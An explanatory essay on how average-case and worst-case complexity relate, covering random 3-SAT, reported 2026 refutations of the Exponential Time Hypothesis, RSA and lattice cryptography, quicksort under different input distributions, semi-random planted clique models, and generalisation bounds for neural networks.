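2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

The average number of solutions to a random 3-SAT formula falls below 1 once there are more than about 5.19 clauses per variable. Solutions usually disappear sooner, at about 4.27, because a few formulas with very many solutions raise the average. Well below that threshold, fast algorithms find a solution. Above it, a program can answer "no" without examining the formula and will almost always be right. But Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed in 1988 that, at any fixed ratio above the threshold, proofs that no solution exists are exponentially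 long if they are of the kind a basic CDCL solver produces.

Near the threshold, even guessing the answer is difficult, and researchers long suspected that such formulas were about as hard as any. *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Vyas and Williams, 2020) showed that an existing algorithm runs slightly faster on random formulas than anyone could then guarantee in the worst case, though it still takes exponential time.

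Researchers disagree about which difference between industrial and random formulas makes the industrial ones easy. Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman suggested in 2003 that a few key variables control the rest. They defined a backdoor as a set of variables that, once set correctly, leaves a formula that a fast procedure can solve. They found a backdoor of only 12 variables in a logistics planning problem with 6,783. Backdoors in hard random 3-SAT formulas seem to need roughly 30% of the variables.

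Twelve variables have only 4,096 combinations of values, so a solver given the backdoor would finish quickly. But finding the backdoor by trying every set of 12 variables with every combination of values would take about 10⁴¹ attempts. Much of the solver's speed must therefore come from its rules for choosing variables, and the existence of a small backdoor doesn't explain how those rules make it fast.

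Another proposal concerns community structure. Link two variables whenever they appear in the same clause, then divide the variables into groups. The modularity of the division is

Q = Σ [ share of links inside group g − (share of link ends in group g)² ], summed over groups

With ten groups of equal size and 90% of links inside them, the modularity Q is 0.9 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.8. Carlos Ansótegui, Jesús Giráldez-Cru and Jordi Levy reported in 2012 that most industrial formulas have high modularity, which random formulas lack. In 2014 Zack Newsham and colleagues found that community structure predicted running time better than the number of variables and clauses.

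But high modularity alone does not make a formula easy. If ten copies of a hard random formula are combined, each with its own variables, the result has a modularity of at least 0.9 and is no easier than one copy. Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia proved in 2016 that formulas with strong communities can be exponentially hard for CDCL solvers, even when drawn at random from a model meant to resemble industrial formulas. Modularity therefore seems to be a sign of some other property that makes industrial formulas easier to solve.

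Visible structure also doesn't guarantee that an instance is easy. Consider a formula that encodes the statement that 11 pigeons fit into 10 holes with no two sharing. A person sees at once that this is false, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest proofs in the system CDCL relies on grow exponentially with the number of holes. His result doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, and solvers do slow down on such formulas unless they have special techniques for counting or symmetry.

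Solvers have also improved a great deal. In 2023, Armin Biere and colleagues ran SAT solvers from three decades on the same modern computers. The newer ones generally solved more of the test formulas, so faster hardware cannot account for all the progress. In 2024, Marijn Heule and Manfred Scheucher used a solver to show that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. The computation took about 17,300 processor-hours, so "tractable in practice" can mean anything from a fraction of a second to about two years on a single processor.

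### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

NP-hardness leaves open how slow the worst case must be. Trying every assignment for a 3-SAT formula with n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps, and researchers have gradually reduced this. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems, gives the record in August 2026 as about 1.307ⁿ. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). If ETH is true, this kind of progress has a limit. ETH is much stronger than P ≠ NP, which would still allow an algorithm taking 2^√n steps.

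In k-SAT, each clause has up to k entries. The strong version, SETH, is the conjecture that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT on n variables in time 2^((1−ε)n). If it is true, then as clauses get longer, the best possible running time gets arbitrarily close to that of trying every assignment.

OpenAI refuted both hypotheses on 26 October 2026. According to Fortnow's account in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its algorithm decides k-SAT for every fixed k, and counts the solutions, in time

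(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of n, so no constant c can satisfy ETH. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false too. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains an independent refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both companies also published versions in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Several simpler arguments followed, including an 18-page elementary proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, which Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) describes.

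Many other hardness results had depended on the two hypotheses. If ETH were true, the obvious way to find k people who all know each other in a network of n, which takes time n^O(k), would be essentially the best possible. If SETH were true, finding two perpendicular vectors in a list of n would take nearly n² steps once the vectors are long enough. These conclusions may still be correct, but ETH and SETH no longer support them. Ten years earlier, Fortnow had written in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that assumptions such as SETH did point to extreme hardness, because researchers were unlikely to disprove them in the near future.

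P versus NP remains open, because the new running time is still far above any polynomial. The gain for 3-SAT also does not carry over to all of NP. Fortnow points out that the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour through n cities, still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps. Translating it into 3-SAT doesn't help, because the translation creates too many variables. If n cities become n² variables, an exponent slightly smaller than n² is still much larger than n.

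Practical solving has not changed either. Suppose the hidden constant in the exponent were 1, with logarithms to base 2. For n = 65,536 the exponent would be n, which is no better than trying every assignment. This running time would beat 1.307ⁿ only from about 2⁵⁶⁰ variables, and the real algorithm needs even larger inputs. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's parameters that its fastest version tries every assignment if there are fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that a practical descendant of the algorithm "will never beat" CDCL.

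Engineers were solving huge SAT formulas while most theorists believed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which says that SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. When the hypothesis turned out to be false, the same solvers became no faster. Beliefs about ETH never helped circuit designers predict whether solvers could handle their formulas.

### When ordinary instances are hard

Cryptographers need a problem whose instances are almost all hard, because each user's key is a new instance. The RSA cryptosystem relies on factoring being hard. Its public key contains a number N that is the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds them can read messages encrypted with that key. Factoring is probably not NP-hard, and most whole numbers have a factor that is easy to find, since 77% are divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. But nobody has found an efficient way for ordinary computers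 to factor products of two large random primes. In 2020 a team factored an 829-bit number of this kind using about 2,700 core-years of computing. Most RSA keys now have at least 2,048 bits.

Factoring is hard in practice because people choose hard instances, and it stops being hard when they choose carelessly. In 2012 Nadia Heninger and colleagues obtained the private keys of 0.5% of the machines they found using TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. Devices with poor sources of randomness had generated keys that shared a prime, and comparing two such keys reveals that prime almost immediately. A large quantum computer could also factor ordinary RSA keys efficiently, using an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994.

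A worst-case to average-case reduction is a proof that anyone who can solve random instances of a problem can also solve the hardest ones. Breaking an RSA message with exponent 3 means finding x from N and y, where y is the remainder of x³ after division by N. Suppose N = 33 and y = 5. The attacker picks a random number r that shares no factor with N, say 2, and multiplies y by r³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7. Because r is random, the new target, 7, is a random instance, statistically independent of the original. If a program finds its cube root, 28, then dividing by r gives x = 14, and 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5, as required. A program that worked on 1% of targets would solve any y after an average of about 100 random choices of r. So for a fixed N, either almost all messages are hard to break or none are. The reduction doesn't establish which, and it doesn't relate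 the difficulty of one N to that of another.

Lattice problems have reductions with a wider reach. A lattice is the grid of points obtained by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some starting vectors, and finding its shortest non-zero vector is difficult when there are many dimensions. Miklós Ajtai proved in 1996 that solving certain random lattice problems would make it possible to find fairly short vectors in every lattice of a related size. Oded Regev proved a similar result in 2005 for learning with errors (LWE), in which an attacker sees equations

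a · s + e = b (mod q)

with random a and small random errors e, and must find the secret s. His reduction turns an efficient LWE solver into an efficient quantum algorithm for worst-case lattice problems.

Plain LWE needs large keys, so the systems in wide use add algebraic structure that lets a short list of numbers stand for a large table. The reductions for these versions show only that breaking them is at least as hard as the worst case among lattices with the same structure. If all structured lattices turned out to be easy, the reductions would give no evidence that these versions are secure.

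In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks some of these structured problems. Aaronson (2026) concludes in *Now It Can Be Told* that structured LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, though generic LWE apparently still can. Years earlier, he had asked why the standards did not accept larger keys in exchange for less structure. The result does not endanger current keys. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the advantage appears only when the algebraic structure has an extremely large degree, whereas standardised systems use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. The most practical attacks on those systems ignore the structure.

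The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, puts the attack's running time at n^O(log n) for degree n and a fixed number of structured components (*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). With n = 256, n^(log n) is 2⁶⁴, which a determined attacker might manage. But the O hides a large factor in the exponent, and the panel estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest standard keys. The panel also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of ETH, run on ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time.

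Whether researchers can reduce the computation this attack needs matters because ML-KEM, one of the structured standards, is widely used. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare's network now uses it. ML-KEM's designers increase security by adding components and keeping n at 256, while the new algorithm's advantage comes from increasing n. The panel expects better versions of the attack soon, but doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break real keys.

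## If we average instead, which average should we take?

We can talk about the average RSA key because people generate keys by a known procedure. For most problems nobody knows the distribution of the inputs, so anyone who replaces the worst case with an average has to assume a distribution. Quicksort, one of the most common sorting methods, shows how much the average depends on that assumption.

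### Quicksort on random lists and on real ones

Quicksort, which Tony Hoare invented in 1960, picks one item as the pivot, moves smaller items to its left and larger ones to its right, and then sorts each side the same way. Sedgewick and Wayne explain in *Algorithms* that this takes about 2n ln n comparisons on average for n distinct items in random order. But if the pivot is always the smallest or largest item left, each round removes only one item from those still to be sorted, and the total is about n²/2 comparisons. According to MathWorld, this happens when the list is already in order and the program always uses the first or last item as the pivot.

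For a million items, the average is about 28 million comparisons and the worst case is 500 billion. A home computer making 100 million comparisons a second would need 0.28 seconds for a random list and 83 minutes for a sorted one.

If all orders were equally likely, nobody would ever see a sorted list of a million items, since its probability is one divided by a number with about 5.6 million digits. But *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* (Li and Vitanyi, 1992) notes that the lists programs have to sort are very likely to be sorted or almost sorted already. Tim Peters, who wrote Python's sorting routine, says in *Sorting* (Peters, 2002) that "in real life you almost never see random data". If one list in 100 were already sorted, the average time for a million items would be about 50 seconds. Even one in 18,000 would be enough to double the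 average for randomly ordered lists.

Choosing the pivot at random solves this problem, and Hoare's original program, which Sedgewick and Wayne reproduce in *Quicksort*, already did so. The average is then over the program's own random choices, so the order of the list no longer matters. The analysis still assumes that the items are distinct. Sedgewick and Wayne describe a call to C's sorting function that should have taken seconds but took minutes on a random list of zeros and ones. Some versions of Quicksort need about n² comparisons when all the items are equal, and shuffling equal items doesn't help. Long lists with few distinct values are common, as when sorting job applicants by college.

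The guarantee for random pivots also depends on the list being fixed before the program starts. McIlroy's *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort* (1999) showed that an opponent who chooses the items' values in response to the program's comparisons can make even randomised quicksort take quadratic time.

### A distribution that makes every average a worst case

If real lists are more orderly than random ones, we could give more weight to simple inputs. Ray Solomonoff discovered a general way to do this in 1964, when he was trying to predict how sequences continue. Fix a programming language and let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. The universal distribution gives x the weight

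m(x) = 2^(−K(x))

so each extra bit halves the weight. A program that prints the numbers from one to a million in order might need a few hundred bits. A typical shuffled order needs about 18.5 million, because there are about 2^18,500,000 possible orders. The sorted list therefore has vastly more weight than a typical shuffled one.

Li and Vitanyi proved that under this distribution every algorithm's average running time is of the same order as its worst case. Let T(n) be the longest time an algorithm takes on any input of length n. If the algorithm always stops, there is a constant C, the same for all n, such that

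T(n) / C ≤ average time under m on inputs of length n ≤ T(n)

The upper bound holds because an average cannot exceed the maximum. The lower bound takes three steps:

1. Let w be the slowest input of length n, or the first in alphabetical order if several tie. A program can find w by running the algorithm on every input of length n and timing it. To describe w, we therefore need only the algorithm, this search procedure and n.
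2. The algorithm and the search procedure take a fixed number of bits, d. Specifying n takes more bits, but a description of any input of length n must also determine n, so this cost cancels when we compare inputs of the same length. The input w therefore has a share of at least about 2^(−d) of the total weight at that length.
3. This one input adds at least 2^(−d) × T(n) to the average, so C is about 2^d.

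It follows that Quicksort with a fixed pivot takes time proportional to n² on average under m, and that no algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial average time under m unless P = NP. Up to the constant, the universal distribution is a least favourable distribution for every problem at once. Wei Dai has used the same point in the debate about whether randomised algorithms have a real advantage.

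Li and Vitanyi concluded that worst-case complexity is "of considerable practical importance after all". They argued that real inputs often come from processes a computer could simulate, and that such inputs are distributed roughly like the universal distribution m.

### How large is the constant?

The constant C grows exponentially with the description length d. Suppose d is 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, which would be very short for an algorithm and a search procedure. Then C is about 10³⁰. For Quicksort on a million items, the theorem guarantees only that the average is at least 500 billion divided by 10³⁰, far less than one comparison. The guarantee would exceed the average for random lists only if the list had more than about 4 × 10³² items. For a million items, the guarantee would be informative only if d were at most 14 bits.

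The constant also depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-word command for "the slowest input to Quicksort", d would be tiny. Theorists usually ignore such differences because changing the language changes K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits. Here, though, those bits determine whether the theorem is informative at realistic input sizes, so choosing a language raises the same problem as choosing a distribution.

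The true average can be high even when the guarantee is weak. Li and Vitanyi point out that the average under the universal distribution gets closer to the worst case when the slow inputs are easier to describe. Sorted lists, which can be slow for Quicksort, are very easy to describe, so this average is a roughly accurate warning about Quicksort's running time.

Their argument that real inputs resemble m is less convincing. For any distribution P that a computer can calculate, P(x) is at most about 2^K(P) times m(x), where K(P) is the length of the shortest program for P. An algorithm that is fast on average under m is therefore also fast under P, apart from that constant factor, but one that is slow under m need not be slow under P. Quicksort, for example, is slow under m but fast when all orders are equally likely, and that distribution is easy to calculate. The factor is also enormous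 for realistic sources. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe how a company's records come about, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the limit rules out almost nothing.

The Klee–Minty cube is another reason for doubt, because it shows that a simple input need not be a likely one. Its constraints follow a pattern that fits on one line, so it has a high weight under m, but the linear programs that planners solve look nothing like it. Sorted lists are common because people and programs have often already sorted the data, and nobody has a similar reason to write down a Klee–Minty cube.

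### Inputs that take too long to find

The proof describes the slowest input as the one found by searching every input of a given length. For inputs of 300 bits, this means running the algorithm about 10⁹⁰ times, which no real process could do. *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions* (Antunes and Fortnow, 2005) therefore counts only programs that finish quickly. It defines Kᵖ(x) as the length of the shortest program that prints x within p steps, where p is a polynomial in the length of x, and gives x the weight 2^(−Kᵖ(x)).

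They compare the new weights with samplable distributions, from which a randomised program can draw inputs in polynomial time. Being samplable is a plausible minimum requirement for a source of real inputs. The comparison relies on a conjecture that some problem solvable in time 2^O(n) needs exponentially large circuits, even if the circuits can solve some problems thought to be harder than NP in a single step. If this is true, then for every samplable distribution there is a time limit p such that the new weights are at least as large as the distribution's own probabilities, up to a factor polynomial in the length of the input.

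Under the same conjecture, they worked out what it takes to be fast on every samplable average. A problem has this property exactly when, for every polynomial p, some algorithm solves each input x in time

2^O( Kᵖ(x) − K(x) + log |x| )

where |x| is the length of x. The difference Kᵖ(x) − K(x) is the number of bits we save by allowing the program unlimited time. For a sorted list it is small because a short program prints the list quickly. It is also small for a typical random string, which has no short description at all. Such an algorithm must therefore run in polynomial time on both, and can be slow only on inputs whose short descriptions take very long to unpack, such as the result of an exhaustive search.

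This makes the universal distribution more realistic, but the theorem cannot help anyone choose a sorting routine because it treats all polynomial running times alike, including n log n and n². The polynomial factor also still contains the constants that weaken Li and Vitanyi's theorem.

### An algorithm that fits its distribution too well

An average that gives weight to simple inputs can be nearly as pessimistic as the worst case, while one that assumes purely random inputs can make a poor method look good. Suppose any two of 10,000 people know each other with probability one half. Someone secretly picks 1,000 of them at random and introduces them all to one another. The task is to find this group from a record of who knows whom.

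Computer scientists call this the planted clique problem, where a clique is a group whose members all know each other. Finding the largest clique in an arbitrary network is NP-hard. But in a purely random network of n people, the largest clique has only about 2 log₂ n members, or 27 here, so a planted group of 1,000 stands out.

Luděk Kučera observed in 1995 that if the group is large enough, one can find its members by picking the people with the most acquaintances. An outsider knows about 5,000 people, with a standard deviation of 50. A member knows the other 999 members and about half of the 9,000 outsiders, or roughly 5,500 people. A cut-off at 5,250 separates members from outsiders perfectly more than 99% of the time.

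This method works once the group is larger than some constant times √(n log n). Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, use more sophisticated methods to find groups as small as 0.332√n in roughly the time it takes to multiply two n × n matrices. They report that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for groups much smaller than √n. For 10,000 people, √(n log n) is only about three times √n, so counting acquaintances looks almost as good as the best known methods under this distribution.

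Roughgarden nevertheless calls the algorithm useless, because it depends on a detail of the model. Guruswami and Wang (2025), in *Semirandom Planted Clique via 1-norm Isometry Property*, point out that it is easy to trick. If one outsider gets 1,000 extra acquaintances, that person knows about 6,000 people and moves to the top of the list, even though only 1,000 of the network's roughly 25 million links have changed. The same thing can happen without an adversary, since in any real social network some people know far more people than others do.

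### Letting an adversary change part of the input

One way to depend less on the choice of distribution is to use a semi-random model, which Avrim Blum and Joel Spencer proposed in 1995. An input is drawn from a distribution, and an adversary then changes it within stated limits. An algorithm that works in such a model cannot rely on every detail of the distribution.

In one version, the adversary may only remove links, and may not remove those between two members of the planted group. *Algorithms approaching the threshold for semi-random planted clique* (2022) describes these deletions as helpful in principle, since the planted group remains the largest clique. But they can make the method that counts acquaintances fail. If each member loses 1,000 links to outsiders, members know about 4,500 people on average and outsiders about 4,890. The 1,000 people with the most acquaintances are then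 almost certainly all outsiders, even though the adversary has removed only 4% of the links.

Uriel Feige and Robert Krauthgamer found an algorithm that still works after any such deletions, for groups larger than a constant times √n. It solves an easier problem to get an upper bound on the size of the largest clique. Before the deletions, this bound almost always equals k, the size of the planted group. Removing links cannot raise the bound, and it cannot fall below k because the group is still there, so the adversary cannot change it.

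In another version, the links between members and outsiders stay random, but the adversary may rearrange all the links among outsiders. Steinhardt defends this model in *Does robustness imply tractability?* (2017), arguing that links that don't involve a group's members should not affect whether the group counts as a community. Because the adversary can create other cliques just as large, the algorithm needs a hint, such as the name of one member, or must return a short list of candidates.

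Steinhardt proved that no method can recover groups much smaller than √n in this model, even with unlimited computing time. He constructed networks in which everyone belongs to two cliques of about that size, and showed that these networks are almost indistinguishable from ones the adversary could produce. Someone given one member's name therefore cannot tell which of that person's two cliques is the planted one. In the purely random model, exhaustive search can find groups as small as just over 2 log₂ n. Much of what is theoretically possible for small groups therefore depends on outsiders' links being exactly random.

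For larger groups, efficient methods exist. Guruswami and Wang analyse one that builds on comparing two people's lists of acquaintances, adding 1 for each person the lists agree on and subtracting 1 for each person they disagree on. In the example, two members score about 1,000, give or take 100, because they agree on the whole group. A member and an outsider normally score about 0. The adversary can raise an outsider's score with a few members, but not with most of them. The full method combines three people's lists at a time, which makes the scores harder to manipulate, and works for groups as small as about √(n log n).

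The guarantee covers only the changes the model allows. Błasiok, Buhai and colleagues, who designed this method, say in *Semirandom Planted Clique and the Restricted Isometry Property* (2024) that it does not handle an adversary who can also delete links between members and outsiders, which is the change that ruined the acquaintance count. They leave open whether any efficient method can handle both kinds of change when the group's size is close to √n.

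An adversary who controls only a small part of the input can also make a problem as hard as it is in the worst case. *How to hide a clique?* (2020) studies random networks in which an adversary chooses where to place a clique, a group whose members are all connected to each other. Known algorithms still find the clique for some combinations of clique size and network density, but for others the problem becomes NP-hard, even though most of the network is random.

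### How wrong can the distribution be?

For running times, we can calculate how much an error in the distribution could matter. If a share ε of the inputs comes from somewhere other than the assumed distribution, the true average is at most

(1 − ε) × assumed average + ε × worst case

Merge sort's worst case is close to its average, so an error in the assumed distribution of lists hardly matters. For fixed-pivot Quicksort on a million items, the worst case is 18,000 times the average, so the distribution has to be right to within about one list in 18,000. To be 95% confident that slow lists are rarer than that, someone would need to see about 54,000 lists without a slow one, and future lists would have to come from the same source. The worst case is therefore useful even to someone who plans to rely on an average, because it determines how much evidence they need.

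If an algorithm can give wrong answers, as in the clique problem, we can change the inputs and see whether the answers change. For example, giving one outsider 1,000 extra acquaintances exposes the weakness of the acquaintance count. The quality of the test depends on how well the changes reflect the ways real inputs differ from the model.

Peters used evidence about real inputs when he designed Timsort, Python's sorting method. It finds and merges runs, which are stretches of a list already in order, so sorting an already sorted list takes time proportional to its length. According to *Multiway Powersort* (2022), the standard libraries of Java, Android, Rust and Swift, among others, also adopted sorting of this kind. In tests on lists of ten million numbers with about 100 long runs, *Nearly-Optimal Mergesorts* (2018) found that a standard library's Quicksort took twice as long as either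 Timsort or a related method called Powersort. Methods of this kind lost little speed on lists with no runs to exploit, so they remain a reasonable choice even if a programmer overestimates how orderly the data will be.

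## Do worst-case theorems predict how hard it is to learn from data?

Tim Peters could look at typical lists before he designed Timsort, but a machine-learning program has to find the patterns in its data itself. It receives correctly labelled examples and must produce a rule for labelling new ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who wants to tell good mangoes from bad ones by colour and softness. Each mango is a point in a square whose axes are colour and softness, and the shopper knows which of the mangoes she has already eaten were good. One simple kind of rule draws a straight line across the square and labels everything on one side "good".

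### A guarantee for every distribution

The standard worst-case guarantee is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed in the 1970s and Leslie Valiant in 1984. Fix a class of rules, such as all straight lines, and assume that one of them labels every example correctly. A learner (a learning algorithm) meets the guarantee if, for every error level ε and failure probability δ, there is a sample size n at which

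Pr[ error ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ for every distribution of examples and every correct rule in the class

The error is the probability that the learned rule mislabels a new example from the same distribution. We can picture an adversary who knows the learner and picks both the distribution and the correct rule. The examples are then drawn independently at random from that distribution, so this adversary is weaker than one who chooses each example in turn.

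The sample size depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split three mangoes in all eight ways, provided the three points are not in a row. They cannot do this for any four points. If the four are the corners of a square, for example, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. Straight lines therefore have d = 3. For a class of VC dimension d, the number of examples needed is proportional to

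(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε

There is a version with an explicit constant for the error averaged over random samples. In 1994, David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth found a method whose expected error is at most d/(n + 1), whatever the distribution. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) state in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that the best possible worst-case error is within a constant factor of d/n until that ratio reaches 1. A shopper who uses the 1994 method after eating 299 mangoes has an expected error of at most 3/300, or 1%, which is a useful guarantee that requires no knowledge of how mangoes vary.

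The same formula is useless for neural networks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained Inception, an image classifier with 1,649,402 adjustable parameters, on CIFAR-10. This dataset has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. If the VC dimension is about as large as the number of parameters, the bound on the error is 33, although no error rate can exceed 1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10% would take 16.5 million photographs. The network's actual error on new photographs was about 14%. The formula is for two labels and CIFAR-10 has ten, but the versions for more labels have the same problem.

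### No free lunch

A cleverer proof could not remove this problem, because no learner does well on every task. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David give a precise version of this no-free-lunch theorem in their 2014 textbook. Take any learner for yes-or-no labels that sees n examples, and any collection of more than 2n possible items. There is a distribution over the items, and a rule that labels them all correctly, for which the learner's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The proof has four steps:

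1. Pick 2n of the items, make them equally likely, and consider all 2²ⁿ ways to label them.
2. Choose one of these labellings at random. The learner sees at most n of the items, and the labels of the others are independent coin flips about which it has no information.
3. On average the learner therefore mislabels half of the unseen items. These make up at least half of the total, so its average error is at least 1/4.
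4. At least one labelling must be as bad as the average. Since the error cannot exceed 1, an expected error of 1/4 means that the error is at least 1/8 at least one time in seven.

David Wolpert's 1996 version shows that every learner's accuracy on unseen items, averaged over all labellings, is exactly 50%. This includes a learner that always predicts the opposite of the pattern it has found. The uniform distribution over labellings is therefore least favourable, and the choice of learner makes no difference under it.

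Wolpert's average assumes a world in which a thousand good soft mangoes are no evidence about whether the next soft mango will be good. The textbook version doesn't assume this, since it shows only that every learner does badly on some task. How much that task matters depends on how likely it is to come up.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that such tasks are rare because real data are highly compressible. Random labels are almost never highly compressible. The chance that 50,000 random yes-or-no labels have a description even 100 bits shorter than the plain list is less than one in 10²⁹.

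To show that real labels are different, Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks as compressors. A classifier that gives the correct label a high probability allows a short code for that label, so the compressed size is the total length of the codes plus the size of the classifier. Written out directly, the CIFAR-10 training labels take about 166,000 bits. A classifier that shortened the codes to 0.7 bits per label would save 131,000 bits, so the labels would be compressible if the classifier itself fit into about 16 kilobytes. For CIFAR-10 and most of the tabular datasets they tried, the researchers compressed the labels to well below the direct length.

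They also argue that learners share a bias toward simple patterns. They fed tables about advertising clicks and airline delays to networks designed for images, treating each column as a pixel. The networks still learned, and a bound based on the networks' compressed size accounted for most of their accuracy. The language model GPT-3 assigned higher probability to number sequences with short formulas, and even untrained models of the same type were somewhat biased toward simple sequences.

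This is a good answer to Wolpert's theorem, since it rules out uniformly random labels as a model of these data sets. It is weaker evidence about the world in general, because people publish a table as a prediction problem when they expect some columns to predict another. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that the way people collect and organise data may be part of the reason it contains simple patterns.

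### Training on random labels

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues made it very hard to believe that training reaches only a small subset, with a modest VC dimension, of the vast number of rules a neural network could in principle represent. Many researchers had hoped this was true because it would explain the networks' success without assumptions about the data. Zhang's team replaced the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained the same networks with the same settings. The figures below are for training without the usual techniques for preventing overfitting.

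| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only slightly longer than with the correct labels. Their accuracy on new photographs was about 10%, the same as guessing. Networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels.

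VC dimension depends only on the class of rules, which is the same for true and random labels. A bound based only on VC dimension must therefore also hold for the run with random labels, where the gap between training and test accuracy is 90 percentage points. This means the bound can't be below 90 points for the true labels, where Inception's actual gap was 14. Considering only the rules that training can reach doesn't help, because training did reach rules that fit random labels. The number of parameters is also a poor guide, since the networks in the first and last rows of the table are nearly equal in size but differ by 33 points.

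Deliberate restraints on the network did not explain its accuracy on new images either. Training with two standard ones, randomly cropped images and a penalty on large parameters, raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

None of this contradicts the PAC theorems. They guarantee that a class with a small VC dimension generalises, meaning that its accuracy on new examples is close to its accuracy in training. They don't establish how a class with a large VC dimension performs on a particular distribution. A 2010 blog post, *The Cult of Universality in Statistical Learning Theory*, had already illustrated this with a linear classifier that memorises its own mistakes. Suppose the shopper's line misjudges 50 of 1,000 mangoes. She memorises those 50 and gives any new mango within 0.0001 of one of them in the square the same label. Her rule can now fit any training set perfectly,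 so its VC dimension is infinite. But if mangoes are spread evenly over the square, the memorised points affect only about one new mango in 600,000, so her rule is still effectively a straight line.

### Bounds that depend on what the learner found

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older theory already covers such cases. One of the results he relies on replaces the size of the whole class with a prior P, which gives each rule h a weight before anyone sees the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

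true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The proof starts with one rule h fixed in advance. The chance that its training error is below its true error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this limit equal to δP(h) and solving for t gives the square root above. Since the weights P(h) add up to at most 1, the chance that the bound fails for any rule is at most δ.

We can choose the weights by fixing a code and giving a rule whose description takes L bits the weight 2^(−L), much as the universal distribution does. The term ln(1/P(h)) is then L ln 2. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap between true and training error is as follows:

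| Rule | Length in bits | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inception, storing each parameter in 32 bits | 52.8 million | No guarantee |
| Any rule that fits 50,000 random ten-way labels | At least about 166,000 | No guarantee |
| A network compressed to one kilobyte | 8,000 | 24 percentage points |

If the one-kilobyte network has a training error of 10%, its true error is at most 34%, compared with 90% for guessing. The bound therefore differs for true and random labels, which a bound based on VC dimension cannot do. It is still a worst-case theorem, because it holds for every distribution, but its penalty depends on the rule the learner found. A learner that finds a simple rule therefore gets a good guarantee even if it could have represented very complicated ones.

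PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extend this to a learner that picks its rule at random from a distribution Q. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with a measure of how far Q is from P. This lowers the penalty when many nearby parameter settings work equally well, because the learner doesn't have to specify one of them exactly.

Wilson attributes the simple rules that networks learn to a "soft inductive bias", meaning that the learner can represent almost anything but favors some solutions over others that fit equally well. His example is a polynomial with very many terms and a penalty that increases with the power of x. If the points lie on a line, the penalty leads the learner to a line, but with enough evidence the learner can still fit a complicated curve. Such a polynomial can also fit pure noise perfectly, as the networks did.

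*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) extends these bounds to large language models by encoding the training process instead of the parameters. A description that stores every parameter in 4 bits grows with the model, whether or not the model has learned more. In the paper's method, a "student" model generates possible training texts, and a "teacher" that has learned from real data selects the ones on which the student trains. The final student can be rebuilt from its starting point and the list of selections. The list is short because each selection needs bits only to the extent that teacher and student disagree.

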